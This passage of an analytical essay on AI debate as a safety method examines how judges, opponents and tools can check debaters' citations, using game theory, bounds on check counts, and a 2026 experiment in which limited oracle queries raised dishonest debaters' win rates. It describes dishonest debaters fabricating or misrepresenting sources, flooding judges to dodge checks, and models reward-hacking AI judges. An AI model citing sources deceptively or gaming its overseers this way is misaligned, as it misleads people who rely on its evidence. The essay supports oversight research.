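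A judge has no side to defend but does have limited patience, and Michael and colleagues built this into their scoring. A judge who extended the debate *t* times and ended with probability *p* on the right answer scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

One more round therefore lowered the judge's score as much as ending 80% sure of the right answer instead of 83% sure. Judges still often stopped too soon. In the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round 25% of the time and immediately after switching answers 8% of the time. The penalty may not have caused this, but a judge who also lost points for opening sources would probably open very few.

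A neutral tool avoids these problems for the existence and quotation checks, which cost almost nothing to run and can reasonably be left to a program that compares strings. The support check requires judgment, so it is less reasonable to let a model's view of a disputed study settle the debate. Michael and colleagues make a related point about court systems in which a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. An AI could fill that role only if its training made it seek the truth, which is the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

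### Who does the work and who bears the loss

The participant who checks a citation doesn't have to be the one who is penalized if it fails. A tool could open every link, and a debater who cited a dead one could lose that citation. An opponent could spend an hour finding a misquotation and be compensated with points from the other side's score.

The distinction matters most when a check settles nothing, for example because the only copy of a report is in a closed archive. Courts often face this situation. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts the legal scholar Allen's view that courts may legitimately reason from a lack of proof because they have to decide with incomplete knowledge. A debate judge has to decide too. If the judge simply gives an unresolved citation no weight, the debater who cited it bears a small loss.

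The opponent could also start a check, with the citing debater doing most of the work. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. Either could then quote a passage from the other's text and call it unsupported, and its author would have to produce the supporting sentences. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she would expect to run debates in practice. But the whole argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write down, and she and Christiano had hoped that debate could settle much larger ones.

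This arrangement is attractive for citations because the opponent writes only one line, much like the debater who cited the source, and the side that claims to have read the document has to find the passage. But demanding support takes so little effort that an opponent could do it for every citation just to use up the other side's turns.

Cross-examination is another test that takes little of the judge's time, because the questioning happens outside the main debate. In the protocol of Barnes and colleagues, a debater can put a short question to a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made its statement. The debater may ask around ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. They designed this to expose ambiguous arguments, but it could work for sources too. If several copies of a debater name different pages for the same 30% figure, the debater may not have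 read the study.

Such a test can mislead the judge, because the questioner chooses which answer to show. An honest model that gives the wrong page 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in ten, so the judge should see all the answers. Consistent answers don't prove much, since a debater that made up a page number and wrote it in its notes will repeat it.

### How many checks deter a bad citation?

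Suppose a debater is considering one bad citation. Let *g* be its gain if nobody detects the problem, *P* its loss if somebody does, *q* the chance of a check and *r* the checker's recall. The chance that a check takes place and catches the citation is *qr*. On average, the bad citation is worth

(1 − *qr*)*g* − *qrP*.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, which means that

*q* > *g* / (*r*(*g* + *P*)).

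Suppose an undetected bad citation raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, so *g* = 0.1, and let *P* = 1, the value of a whole debate. The best checker in the test by Tong and colleagues had a recall of about 0.8 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The threshold is then 0.1 / (0.8 × 1.1), or about 0.114, so checking one citation in eight would be enough.

A plain forfeit is a weaker penalty than *P* = 1, because the debater loses only the chance of winning it already had. For a debater with a 50% chance, *P* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 21%. For a debater with a 10% chance, the threshold is 62.5%. Below a 2.5% chance, even checking every citation wouldn't deter the debater. Debaters assigned the wrong answer will often be in this position. To deter them, training has to impose a further penalty on top of losing the debate.

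The condition also depends on which bad citations the checker can catch. The recall of 0.8 comes from a test on faulty references, but a debater will prefer the kinds of bad citation that the checker usually misses. If *r* is only 0.2 for those, the threshold is 45%. For an accurate citation of an unrepresentative study, *r* is zero in all three tests, so no amount of checking individual citations will deter it.

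How the penalty varies with the number of bad citations also matters for training. Barnes and colleagues told judges that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. They worried that this rule might reward only perfect honesty, giving a model little reason to become somewhat more honest. If a tool with a recall of 0.8 checks everything, a debater with three bad citations goes uncaught 0.8% of the time, one with two goes uncaught 4% of the time, and one with a single bad citation goes uncaught 20% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last one. A commenter on their post replied that if both debaters are dishonest, the one that lies more often will usually get caught first, which rewards gradual improvement. A separate deduction for each bad citation would reward it more directly.

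### What the checks cost honest debaters

Tong and colleagues' checker flagged 1.9% of sound references. If it checks each of an honest debater's ten citations with probability *q*, and every flag costs *P*, the expected wrongful penalty is

10 × *q* × 0.019 × *P*.

The table gives this penalty at the lowest rate of checking that deters cheating, for several values of *P*.

| Loss for a bad citation (*P*) | Share of citations to check | Honest debaters with at least one false flag | Expected wrongful penalty |
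|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 11.3% | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 3.9% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 11.4% | 2.1% | 0.022 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.024 |

Heavier penalties greatly reduce the amount of checking needed and barely change what honest debaters lose on average, but they concentrate the loss on fewer debaters. At *P* = 1, about 2 in 100 honest debaters lose the value of one debate, while at *P* = 10, about 2 in 1,000 lose the value of ten.

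Checking more than deterrence requires also discourages honest debaters from citing useful sources. If the tool checks all ten citations and each flag carries a penalty of 1, the expected wrongful penalty is 0.19, almost twice what a cheater gains from one undetected bad citation. An honest debater would then do better to leave out any source that improved its chances by less than 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points at the lower rate of checking.

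The best remedy is probably to have a reviewer check each flagged citation before any penalty. Suppose the reviewer clears nine out of ten false flags but also wrongly clears one in ten of the bad citations flagged. Recall falls to 0.72, so the share of citations to check rises from 11.4% to 12.6%, but the expected wrongful penalty falls from 0.022 to 0.0024. The reviewer would have little work, because the tool raises few flags at this rate of checking.

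### Why an opponent stops checking

So far *q* has been a number that whoever runs the debate can set. If the opponent does the checking, *q* depends on what the opponent gets out of it. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *b* the chance that a citation is bad, and *R* the reward for exposing it. Checking is worthwhile only if

*b* × *r* × *R* > *c*.

In a zero-sum debate, exposing a bad citation turns the other side's gain of *g* into a loss of *P*, so *R* = *g* + *P* = 1.1. With a checking cost of 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the average payoffs are:

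| | Opponent checks | Opponent doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citation | Debater −0.78, opponent +0.77 | Debater +0.10, opponent −0.10 |
| Sound citation | Debater 0, opponent −0.01 | Debater 0, opponent 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the opponent always checks, the debater stops cheating, so the opponent has no reason to keep paying for checks. Once the opponent stops checking, the debater gains by cheating again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and in its only equilibrium both sides choose at random. The opponent checks 11.4% of citations, which is the deterrence threshold, and the debater cheats on *c* / (*rR*) of them, or 1.1%.

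The rate of cheating therefore depends partly on the opponent's costs. If the citing debater gives no page number and a check costs 0.1 instead of 0.01, the rate rises to 11.4%. This is another argument for advance proof, because easier checks reduce cheating even when the penalty stays the same.

It also matters whether the organizer adds the points deducted from the cheater to the opponent's score. If not, exposing a bad citation gains the opponent only the 0.1 it would otherwise have lost, and the rate of cheating is 12.5%. A larger penalty wouldn't lower that rate, because the opponent would respond by checking less.

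Computer scientists call a similar problem in blockchains the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together. Each computer should check the transactions that others add, but checking takes time away from work that pays, and a check that finds no error earns nothing. Any one computer can safely skip the checking while the others do it, but errors get in if they all skip it.

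The organizer can get around this in two fairly simple ways. One is to have a tool or the judge check a random 12% of citations whatever the opponent does, which keeps *q* above the threshold. The other is to sometimes plant a bad citation and reward the opponent for finding it, as some distributed computing designs do with planted errors. With the payoffs above, planting slightly more than 1.1% of citations would make checking worthwhile even if nobody cheated. That is about one for every nine debaters who cite ten sources each. The organizer would have to remove the planted citation before the judge decides.

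Trained models may not behave like the players in this calculation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studies a related game in which a prover model breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator model judges how likely they are to be true. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in equilibrium don't reliably lead to the intended behavior in training. An opponent might likewise never learn to check sources, especially if bad ones are too rare for it to be rewarded for checking.

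*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports more encouraging results from models that learned mathematics tasks from an AI judge's scores. When a single model trained alone, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. When models trained by debating each other, accuracy rose along with the scores. So an opponent can stop a model from exploiting a judge's mistakes. But an opponent can look for errors in a mathematical argument just by reading it, which takes much less work than tracking down a cited report.

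The participant who settles a challenge also has to be capable of judging it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate beat consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. Below that level, an opponent might find a real fault in a citation and gain nothing by pointing it out.

### Bonds for challenges

The payoffs above left out false flags, which give the opponent a reason to challenge sound citations. If the checker wrongly flags 1.9% of sound citations and a successful challenge is worth 1.1, a groundless challenge returns 0.021 on average. That is about twice its cost of 0.01, so an opponent would profit by challenging every citation.

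A bond can prevent this. The opponent puts up part of its score when it makes a challenge, and loses it if the checker finds the citation sound. Some blockchain systems work similarly. An operator who posts a result puts down a deposit, anyone can dispute the result for a limited time, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

Let *D* be the bond and *s* the chance that a challenge succeeds. A challenge is worthwhile if *sR* − (1 − *s*)*D* > *c*, or

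*s* > (*c* + *D*) / (*R* + *D*).

| Bond | Lowest chance of success that justifies a challenge |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 48% |

A bond of 0.05 is enough to stop groundless challenges but still lets the opponent act on a modest suspicion. With a bond of 1, the opponent would challenge only if it was almost as likely to be right as wrong, so many bad citations would get through. Small bonds are better here, as long as the checker's false-flag rate is low.

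Barnes and Christiano tried something similar after finding that a dishonest debater could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question. Their "recursion payments" charge a debater a small part of its score for choosing the point that the next round will examine. The debate ends if neither debater will pay, and the program picks one of them at random if both will. Unlike a bond, which a challenger gets back if the challenge turns out to be right, this fee isn't refunded, so it discourages sound and groundless challenges equally.

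Without some charge for objecting, the debater who is losing has the most reason to raise weak objections. Barnes and colleagues observe that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. One of their draft rules for human teams had a similar flaw. It let a team accuse the other of changing what it had meant. A teammate then had to guess which of two answers came from the accused debater's partner, and a correct guess won the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make the accusation.

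The citing debater also needs a reason to admit mistakes. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), who works on debate, notes that a debater has no reason to concede a point unless it gets a reward for doing so. A smaller penalty for withdrawing a citation would provide that reason.

But if debaters can withdraw citations without a penalty, they risk nothing by using a bad one. They keep the gain if nobody challenges it and withdraw it if somebody does. To cancel the expected gain when the opponent challenges 11.4% of citations, the penalty for withdrawing a bad one would have to be at least 0.78, not much below the full penalty of 1. Letting debaters correct flagged references without a penalty has the same weakness if checks are rare. It is much safer when a tool checks every citation, because a bad one then survives only if the tool misses it, and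 the debater gains 0.02 from it on average instead of 0.09. Penalty-free corrections therefore suit the existence and quotation checks, because a tool can run those on every citation. For the support check, debaters could be allowed to withdraw any citation without a penalty until the opponent's first challenge.

### Searching always, by choice or on disagreement

If every check costs money, it is tempting to run one only when the debaters disagree. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, tested a version of this rule in a system that checks factual claims. Three copies of a model, with roles such as critic or scientist, discuss a claim for up to two rounds and then vote on whether it is true. They have no assigned sides. The researchers compared three rules for searching the web:

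- **Optional:** each agent decides in the first round whether to search, depending on how confident it is.
- **Mandatory:** every agent has to search before it first speaks.
- **On disagreement:** searching is optional at first. If the agents agree, the discussion ends. If they don't, they have to search before the second round.

The table gives the F1 scores for detecting false claims, with GPT-4o in all three roles.

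| Test set (number of false claims) | Optional | Mandatory | On disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench (159) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| FacToolQA (56) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| BingCheck (42) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| FELM-WK (85) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| FactEval-CN (55) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that the third rule is less effective than the other two. The three rules' averages are almost identical on false claims, though the third did slightly worse on true claims (0.84, against 0.85 for each of the others). Most of the differences between rules on a single test set could easily be due to chance, since the sets contain few false claims.

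In their error analysis, the third rule failed mainly when all three agents agreed on a wrong answer in the first round, because the discussion then ended before anyone could correct it. Checking only challenged citations has the same weakness. Opposing debaters have more reason to disagree than these agents did, but if they are copies of one model, they may both accept the same false claim. However, in a test with cheaper models, a group of three different models did slightly worse than three copies of GPT-4o-mini, because its members misled each other more often.

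Searching helped the model detect false claims. When Ning and colleagues took the search tool away from GPT-4o-mini, the F1 score for false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.57 on BingCheck and from 0.67 to 0.48 on FacToolQA. Allowing only one round of discussion lowered the score less, to 0.64 on BingCheck and 0.61 on FacToolQA.

The paper has no figures for what each rule cost. With three agents, the mandatory rule needs at least three searches per claim, and the optional rule needs between zero and three. The third rule can need no searches when the agents agree, but up to six if all three search in both rounds, so it saves money only if the agents usually agree. A basic citation lookup is so cheap that it seems a better use of money to check that every source exists, and to use the third rule only for checking whether a source supports the claim.

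### Flooding, caps and charges

A debater can also defeat the checks by citing too much. Suppose the opponent has time for three checks and chooses at random. With ten citations, each has a 30% chance of being checked. With more than 26, the chance falls below the threshold of 11.4%, and a bad citation is worth the risk again. The debater is safer citing 29 sound sources and one bad one, on the point that decides the question, than citing many fabricated sources, because almost any check would then expose one.

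The simplest reply is to limit how much debaters can write. Irving and colleagues limited the length of statements in their original proposal, and Barnes and colleagues allowed only 250 characters for a claim and all its supporting arguments. A full reference takes up most of that. But Barnes and colleagues also found that such tight limits helped the dishonest side. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone at one point and the ice with its air at another, and the honest debater had no room to explain the difference. A short claim about a study could be just as ambiguous. It would be better to cap the number of citations and give debaters enough room to say exactly what each source shows.

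Debaters will adapt to any cap. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes how American school and college debaters speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and suggests that models with a limited number of tokens might switch to a compressed language of their own. With a cap on sources, a debater could cite one review of 200 studies and leave the opponent to work out which of them matter. The cap should therefore apply to passages, so that relying on three findings from one review would use three citations, while relying on the review's overall conclusion would use one.

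A charge for each citation is more flexible, but it doesn't separate good citations from bad. At 0.01 each, a debater would still pay for a bad citation worth 0.1 and leave out a sound one worth 0.005. The charge reduces padding, which makes the remaining citations easier to check. To deter cheating, a rule has to make the debater lose more when a citation fails, for example by taking a deposit and returning it if the citation is sound.

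Charging debaters for each citation might also lead a debater who thinks it is losing to stop offering evidence, and sometimes that debater would be defending the right answer. Making the first five or so citations free would avoid most of this problem. Michael and colleagues had a similar concern about charging for extra rounds. They charged the judge but not the debaters, because they didn't want to give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, and they relied on the judge's impatience to keep the debaters brief.

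The opponent can also flood the debate by challenging every citation, which leaves the other side no room for its argument. Barnes and colleagues list delay and confusion among the ways a dishonest debater might force a draw. A bond makes this expensive, but it may not stop a debater who has already lost the argument. A limit on failed challenges would stop that debater too. Tennis tournaments with video review have used this kind of limit, letting a player who challenges a line call keep the challenge if the review proves the player right.

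## What happens when the judge can afford only a few checks?

A few checks can be enough if they test a point that decides the debate and the checker gets that point right. Otherwise they can make the judge's decisions worse. In a small experiment from 2026, a dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could check nothing and 8.8% when the same judge could make one check.

Take a debater who cites 20 sources, two of them badly, and a judge who can check five. If the judge picks at random, the chance of missing both bad citations is

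C(18,5) / C(20,5) = 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.55,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The judge would need six checks for a better than even chance of catching at least one, and 14 for a 90% chance. That may be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large, but it leaves this judge poorly informed about this debate.

An opponent who knows which citation is bad can point to it, and the judge then needs only one check. Even an unreliable opponent helps a lot. If the opponent finds a bad citation half of the time, and the judge makes five random checks when the opponent finds nothing, the chance of catching one rises from 45% with random checks alone to 72%.

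### Narrowing the dispute to one point

Debate was designed from the start for a judge who can make only a few checks. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over how many primes there are below some large number, say a million. Alice gives a count for the whole range and one for the lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again. After at most 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and this one test instead of counting all the primes.

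A dispute over a citation could narrow in much the same way, from "research supports the low-emission zone" to one cohort study, then to its findings on asthma, then to a sentence in the results. The opponent chooses which part to dispute at each step, and the judge reads that last sentence in context.

Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie. The judge can therefore rely on many statements when only one can be checked, but only because Bob sees the whole picture. If a paywall keeps an opponent from reading a cited paper, the opponent's silence doesn't show that the citation is accurate.

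Exposing one flaw also settles the debate only if the argument depends on the flawed part. Irving and colleagues recognize that some arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Most arguments from research literature probably combine weak evidence in this way.

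### How few checks theory requires

In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of its argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments therefore stays constant, however long the argument gets. The original theory of debate allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, but in this protocol the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the full argument.

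Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater lists the studies and quotes from each to justify including or excluding it. Suppose it excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters look at only that study. The first debater wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

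The result needs some strong assumptions:

- The debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, given enough time.
- Both debaters can predict accurately what people would say about each step.
- Where people's judgments vary, small shifts in them don't add up to a large change in the conclusion.
- The judgment on the disputed step is right, or at least right on average.

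Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the last assumption fails for some steps.

A constant number of checks can also be large. When judgments vary, the published protocol samples 192*d*² log 100 of them for the disputed step, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. If that measure is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. A practical version would use a much rougher estimate. But the theorem is about how the number of samples grows, so a judge limited to five checks can't use it to work out how many are needed.

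*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge has to read. If a circuit of *m* logic gates could do the whole computation, the judge needs at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or around 20 for an input of a million bits. Nearly all of those bits locate the disputed step and only three come from the step itself, so the 20 bits amount to one check. With 20 citations, the location would take five bits and the judge would open one source. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and whether debates between real language models behave this way is still an open question.

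What if the opponent can't tell which step is wrong? Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show when it can simply pick at random, and their example happens to use cited papers. Alice's claim holds if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and she says that two thirds are. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she counts in her favor, so his chance of hitting a misdescribed paper is at least

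(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Eight such picks catch her about 90% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single bad one overturns the majority. If only one is bad, a random pick has a 2% chance of finding it, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

Li and colleagues deal with this by letting Bob win outright if he shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual pieces. They prove that if a protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, it can't use substantially fewer checks on the same argument than theirs does. The rule seems sensible for fuzzy evidence, but it means that an honest debater loses if the only argument for the truth is fragile.

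The same reasoning shows how much five random checks help when a debater cites 20 sources. The table assumes that the argument fails by the smallest possible margin.

| Sound citations the argument needs | Bad citations if it just fails | Chance that five random checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1 | 75% |
| 19 | 2 | 55% |
| 16 | 5 | 19% |
| 11 | 10 | 1.6% |

Random checks are therefore good at testing an argument that rests on many sources, but when an argument rests on a single source, somebody has to tell the judge which one to check.

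### A listener who can verify one fact

Economists have studied a similar problem with one speaker and no opponent. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) analyzes a case in which the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is, and the listener can verify only one fact. In one of their examples there are three facts, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the listener should say yes if at least two are favorable.

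In terms of citations, suppose a debater says that at least two of three studies found a health benefit, and the judge has time to open only one. The eight possible combinations of results are equally likely. The first three rows below follow from this set-up, and the last is Glazer and Rubinstein's rule.

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Believe the debater without checking | 4 in 8 |
| Let the debater choose which study to open | 3 in 8 |
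| Always open the first study and ignore the debater | 2 in 8 |
| Have the debater name two studies, then open one of them at random | 1.5 in 8 |

Under the last rule, a debater with two or three favorable studies names two of them and always wins, and a debater with none always loses. A debater with exactly one also has to name an unfavorable study, and wrongly wins half of the time. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one favorable study, so the error rate is 3/16, or about 19%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with one check has a lower error rate.

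The rule works because the debater has to commit before it knows which study the judge will open. If the debater chooses the study, it will show its best one, and the judge will do worse than if it ignored the debater.

In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), the debaters can't lie, but they can choose which facts to present. Each of five facts favors one side, the side with the majority should win, and the judge has time to hear only two. If only one debater speaks, and wins by presenting any two facts in its favor, the judge is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If the judge instead requires that the two facts both come from the first three or both from the last two, the errors fall to 4, and any debater with at least three facts in its favor can still win. If one debater presents a fact and the other answers with another, the best rule reduces the errors to 3.

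Most of the improvement in this example comes from how the judge interprets the evidence. A judge who treats two true facts picked by a debater as a fair sample makes more than twice as many mistakes as one who allows for the selection.

### An experiment in which checks did harm

In the 2026 experiment, a single researcher tested limited checking directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three continents, covering their political systems, histories and unresolved problems. The continents were fictional so that the judge couldn't know the answers from training. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to a rival's.

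Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both given the description, debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. This produced 318 transcripts. The judge, either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the transcript. It could send a limited number of queries to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each query had to check whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

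The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row covers only 39 debates, and the others cover all 318. Both judges read the same transcripts at every budget, so the queries are the most likely cause of the change. With one query, the 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. The 8B judge's rose from 59 to 68, which could easily be chance, but its rise to 83 with two queries is less likely to be.

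The perfect score with 20 queries could be due to chance. A judge that was wrong 5.3% of the time would have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 debates right. The result is consistent with the idea that plenty of checking removes the harm, but it doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none.

The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these mistakes. In the first, the judge asked about one of the honest debater's true or nearly true claims, and the oracle rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't say whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which counted against the honest side. About 60%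 of the 70B judge's new mistakes had this cause.

In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge took this as a sign that the debater's answer was right. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes. In a debate about the low-emission zone, a judge would make the same mistake if it confirmed that nitrogen dioxide fell by 30% and then believed the debater about asthma.

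The experiment has clear limits. It is one person's work, and it used one set of invented worlds and two judges from 2024 that are small by the standards of late 2026. The oracle was flawed, and the researcher sees the first type of mistake as more of a design problem than a deep weakness of debate. The 70B judge was also right 98% of the time without any queries, so checking could barely raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. Judges of real citations may start with much lower accuracy.

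Still, a perfect oracle wouldn't have prevented the second type of mistake. Real support checkers also tend to make the first type, rejecting sound claims over small differences in wording.

The 70B judge gave the oracle's answers far too much weight. Suppose the oracle is wrong 10% of the time and the query is about a statement on which the whole debate depends. Before the query, the judge's verdict has a 98% chance of being right, or odds of 49 to 1. An answer against the verdict is nine times as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right, so the odds fall to 49 to 9, which still leaves the verdict an 84% chance of being right. One answer from a fallible oracle therefore shouldn't overturn a verdict that is usually right, especially when the statement is a side issue.

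### How the theory and the experiment fit together

The theory assumes that the judge checks a decisive point and gets a correct answer, but the checks in the experiment often met neither condition. The judge chose its queries alone, after the debate had ended. No debater pointed it to the decisive question, and none could object that the oracle had misread a query or that a confirmed fact was irrelevant.

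If a checker is wrong 10% of the time, an honest debater loses 10% of the debates decided by a single check. Taking the majority of three checks would cut this to 2.8% if the errors were independent. But a checker that reads "without dispute" too literally will probably do so every time, so a second opinion has to come from a different checker or from a person who reads the passage.

Experiments on code give some direct evidence that a well-chosen check helps. In one case from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a program had to decide whether a tree with *n* nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to *s*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied samples and accepted a faulty program. After the critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1, the judge worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

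In another case, an equally helpful critic pointed out that the program failed when *n* was 0, but the judge ignored the warning. The judge wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for that case. The program had no such rule, so the judge had not really checked, yet it accepted the faulty program with high confidence.

Judges also let the debaters decide what to test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper on the same experiments, reports that in 35% to 70% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong program, depending on the models, the judge ran only test cases that the debaters had put in the transcript. This is close to letting a debater choose which cited study the judge opens.

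### When nobody can find the decisive point

When the opponent picks which citation the judge checks, the judge relies on the opponent to know where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest side often didn't know. Against such an "obfuscated argument", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can do no better than guess at random. If one of 20 citations were bad, a single guess would find it 5% of the time.

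This problem is more likely when each source seems fine and the error lies in how a long argument combines them. Simple fabrications don't create it, because the judge can easily catch them by checking whether the source exists.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. The opponent gives a probability that each part of the argument is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater then has to pick a part where that probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the opponent wins. For example, an opponent might give each of 20 citations a 95% chance of being sound. If the argument needs all 20 and their errors are independent, the argument has a 36% chance of holding.

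The drawback is again that the protocol rejects correct arguments that small changes in the probabilities would overturn. The debater has to find a sturdier argument, such as one that would still hold without two or three of its sources.

### Choosing what to check

A judge with few checks should use them on citations that could change the verdict. Before opening a source, the judge can write down what the verdict will be if the citation holds and what it will be if the citation fails. If the two verdicts are the same, the check would be wasted. This habit would also help prevent the 8B judge's typical mistake, since a judge who has written "this wouldn't settle the question" is less likely to be swayed when the fact turns out to be true.

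The opponent can help by naming the disputed claim, the passage to check and what follows for the debate, as in "page 12 reports no effect on asthma, and without that effect the case for the zone fails". The citing debater should be able to reply before the judge checks, because it may agree about what the passage says but deny that this matters. If both sides agree on a fact, the judge has little reason to look it up.

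Some systems already ration scrutiny by how serious the objection is. In *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which answers questions about financial documents, one model drafts a claim and a second attacks it, rating each objection as low, medium or high in severity. Only a high rating triggers a rebuttal, with at most two rebuttals allowed. In a competitive debate, the opponent would have an incentive to rate all its objections high, so the judge would have to rate them itself or penalize objections that fail.

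If the opponent has no specific objection, the judge can borrow Glazer and Rubinstein's rule. The debater lists the citations essential to its case, and the judge opens one of them at random. If four of 20 citations are essential, each of the four has a 25% chance of being checked, compared with 5% if the judge picks from all 20. A debater might leave a bad citation off its list to keep it from being checked, but the judge could then disregard that citation when reaching a verdict.

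When the judge can't check any citations, the safest rule is to give unproven ones no weight. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge of a mathematical solution has no search tool, and its instructions warn that the debater may cite results that don't exist. The judge must mark a solution wrong if the solution relies on an advanced outside result without a full proof. That is reasonable in mathematics, where the debater can write out the proof. But a debater can't reproduce a two-year study of hospital admissions inside a debate, so the same rule would exclude most of the useful evidence on an empirical question.

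### Reporting the result to the judge

In the fictional-worlds experiment, much of the harm came from bare "no" answers, because the judge couldn't see what they were based on. To prevent this, the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has marked at least one passage as supporting or refuting the claim, respectively, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the evidence also has to cover everything the claim asserts. Any conflict between passages has to be stated in the verdict. If a verdict breaks any of these rules, the system changes it to "not enough information".

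That rule would probably have caught the mistake about the Directorate, since no passage described a dispute. The judge should also see the passage and the exact question the checker answered. It could then notice that the passage didn't mention a dispute, so the checker's "no" didn't show that the honest debater was wrong.

The report should also state how many citations nobody checked and who chose the ones to check, because "five citations verified" omits both. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a debater has two bad citations among 20 or none. Five clean checks on randomly chosen citations should lower the probability of two bad ones from 50% to 36%. Five clean checks on citations that the debater picked should barely lower it.

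Researchers who test limited checking should publish the checker's error rate and the judge's accuracy with no checks. They should also report how many verdicts the checks corrected and how many they made wrong, because the net change doesn't show either number. For example, the 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from six to 28 with one query. The query must have made between 22 and 28 right verdicts wrong, depending on how many of the original six mistakes it corrected.

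## How do courts, debate contests and conferences divide the cost?

In US courts, whoever finds a false citation usually bears the cost at first, and a judge may later order the offender to repay it. In American school debate, a team that formally accuses its opponents of faking evidence loses the round if it is wrong. Academic conferences check references themselves and reject offending papers. Court cases involving AI-invented material became somewhat less frequent during 2026, but there is little evidence that penalties were the cause.

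### Who finds the fakes in court

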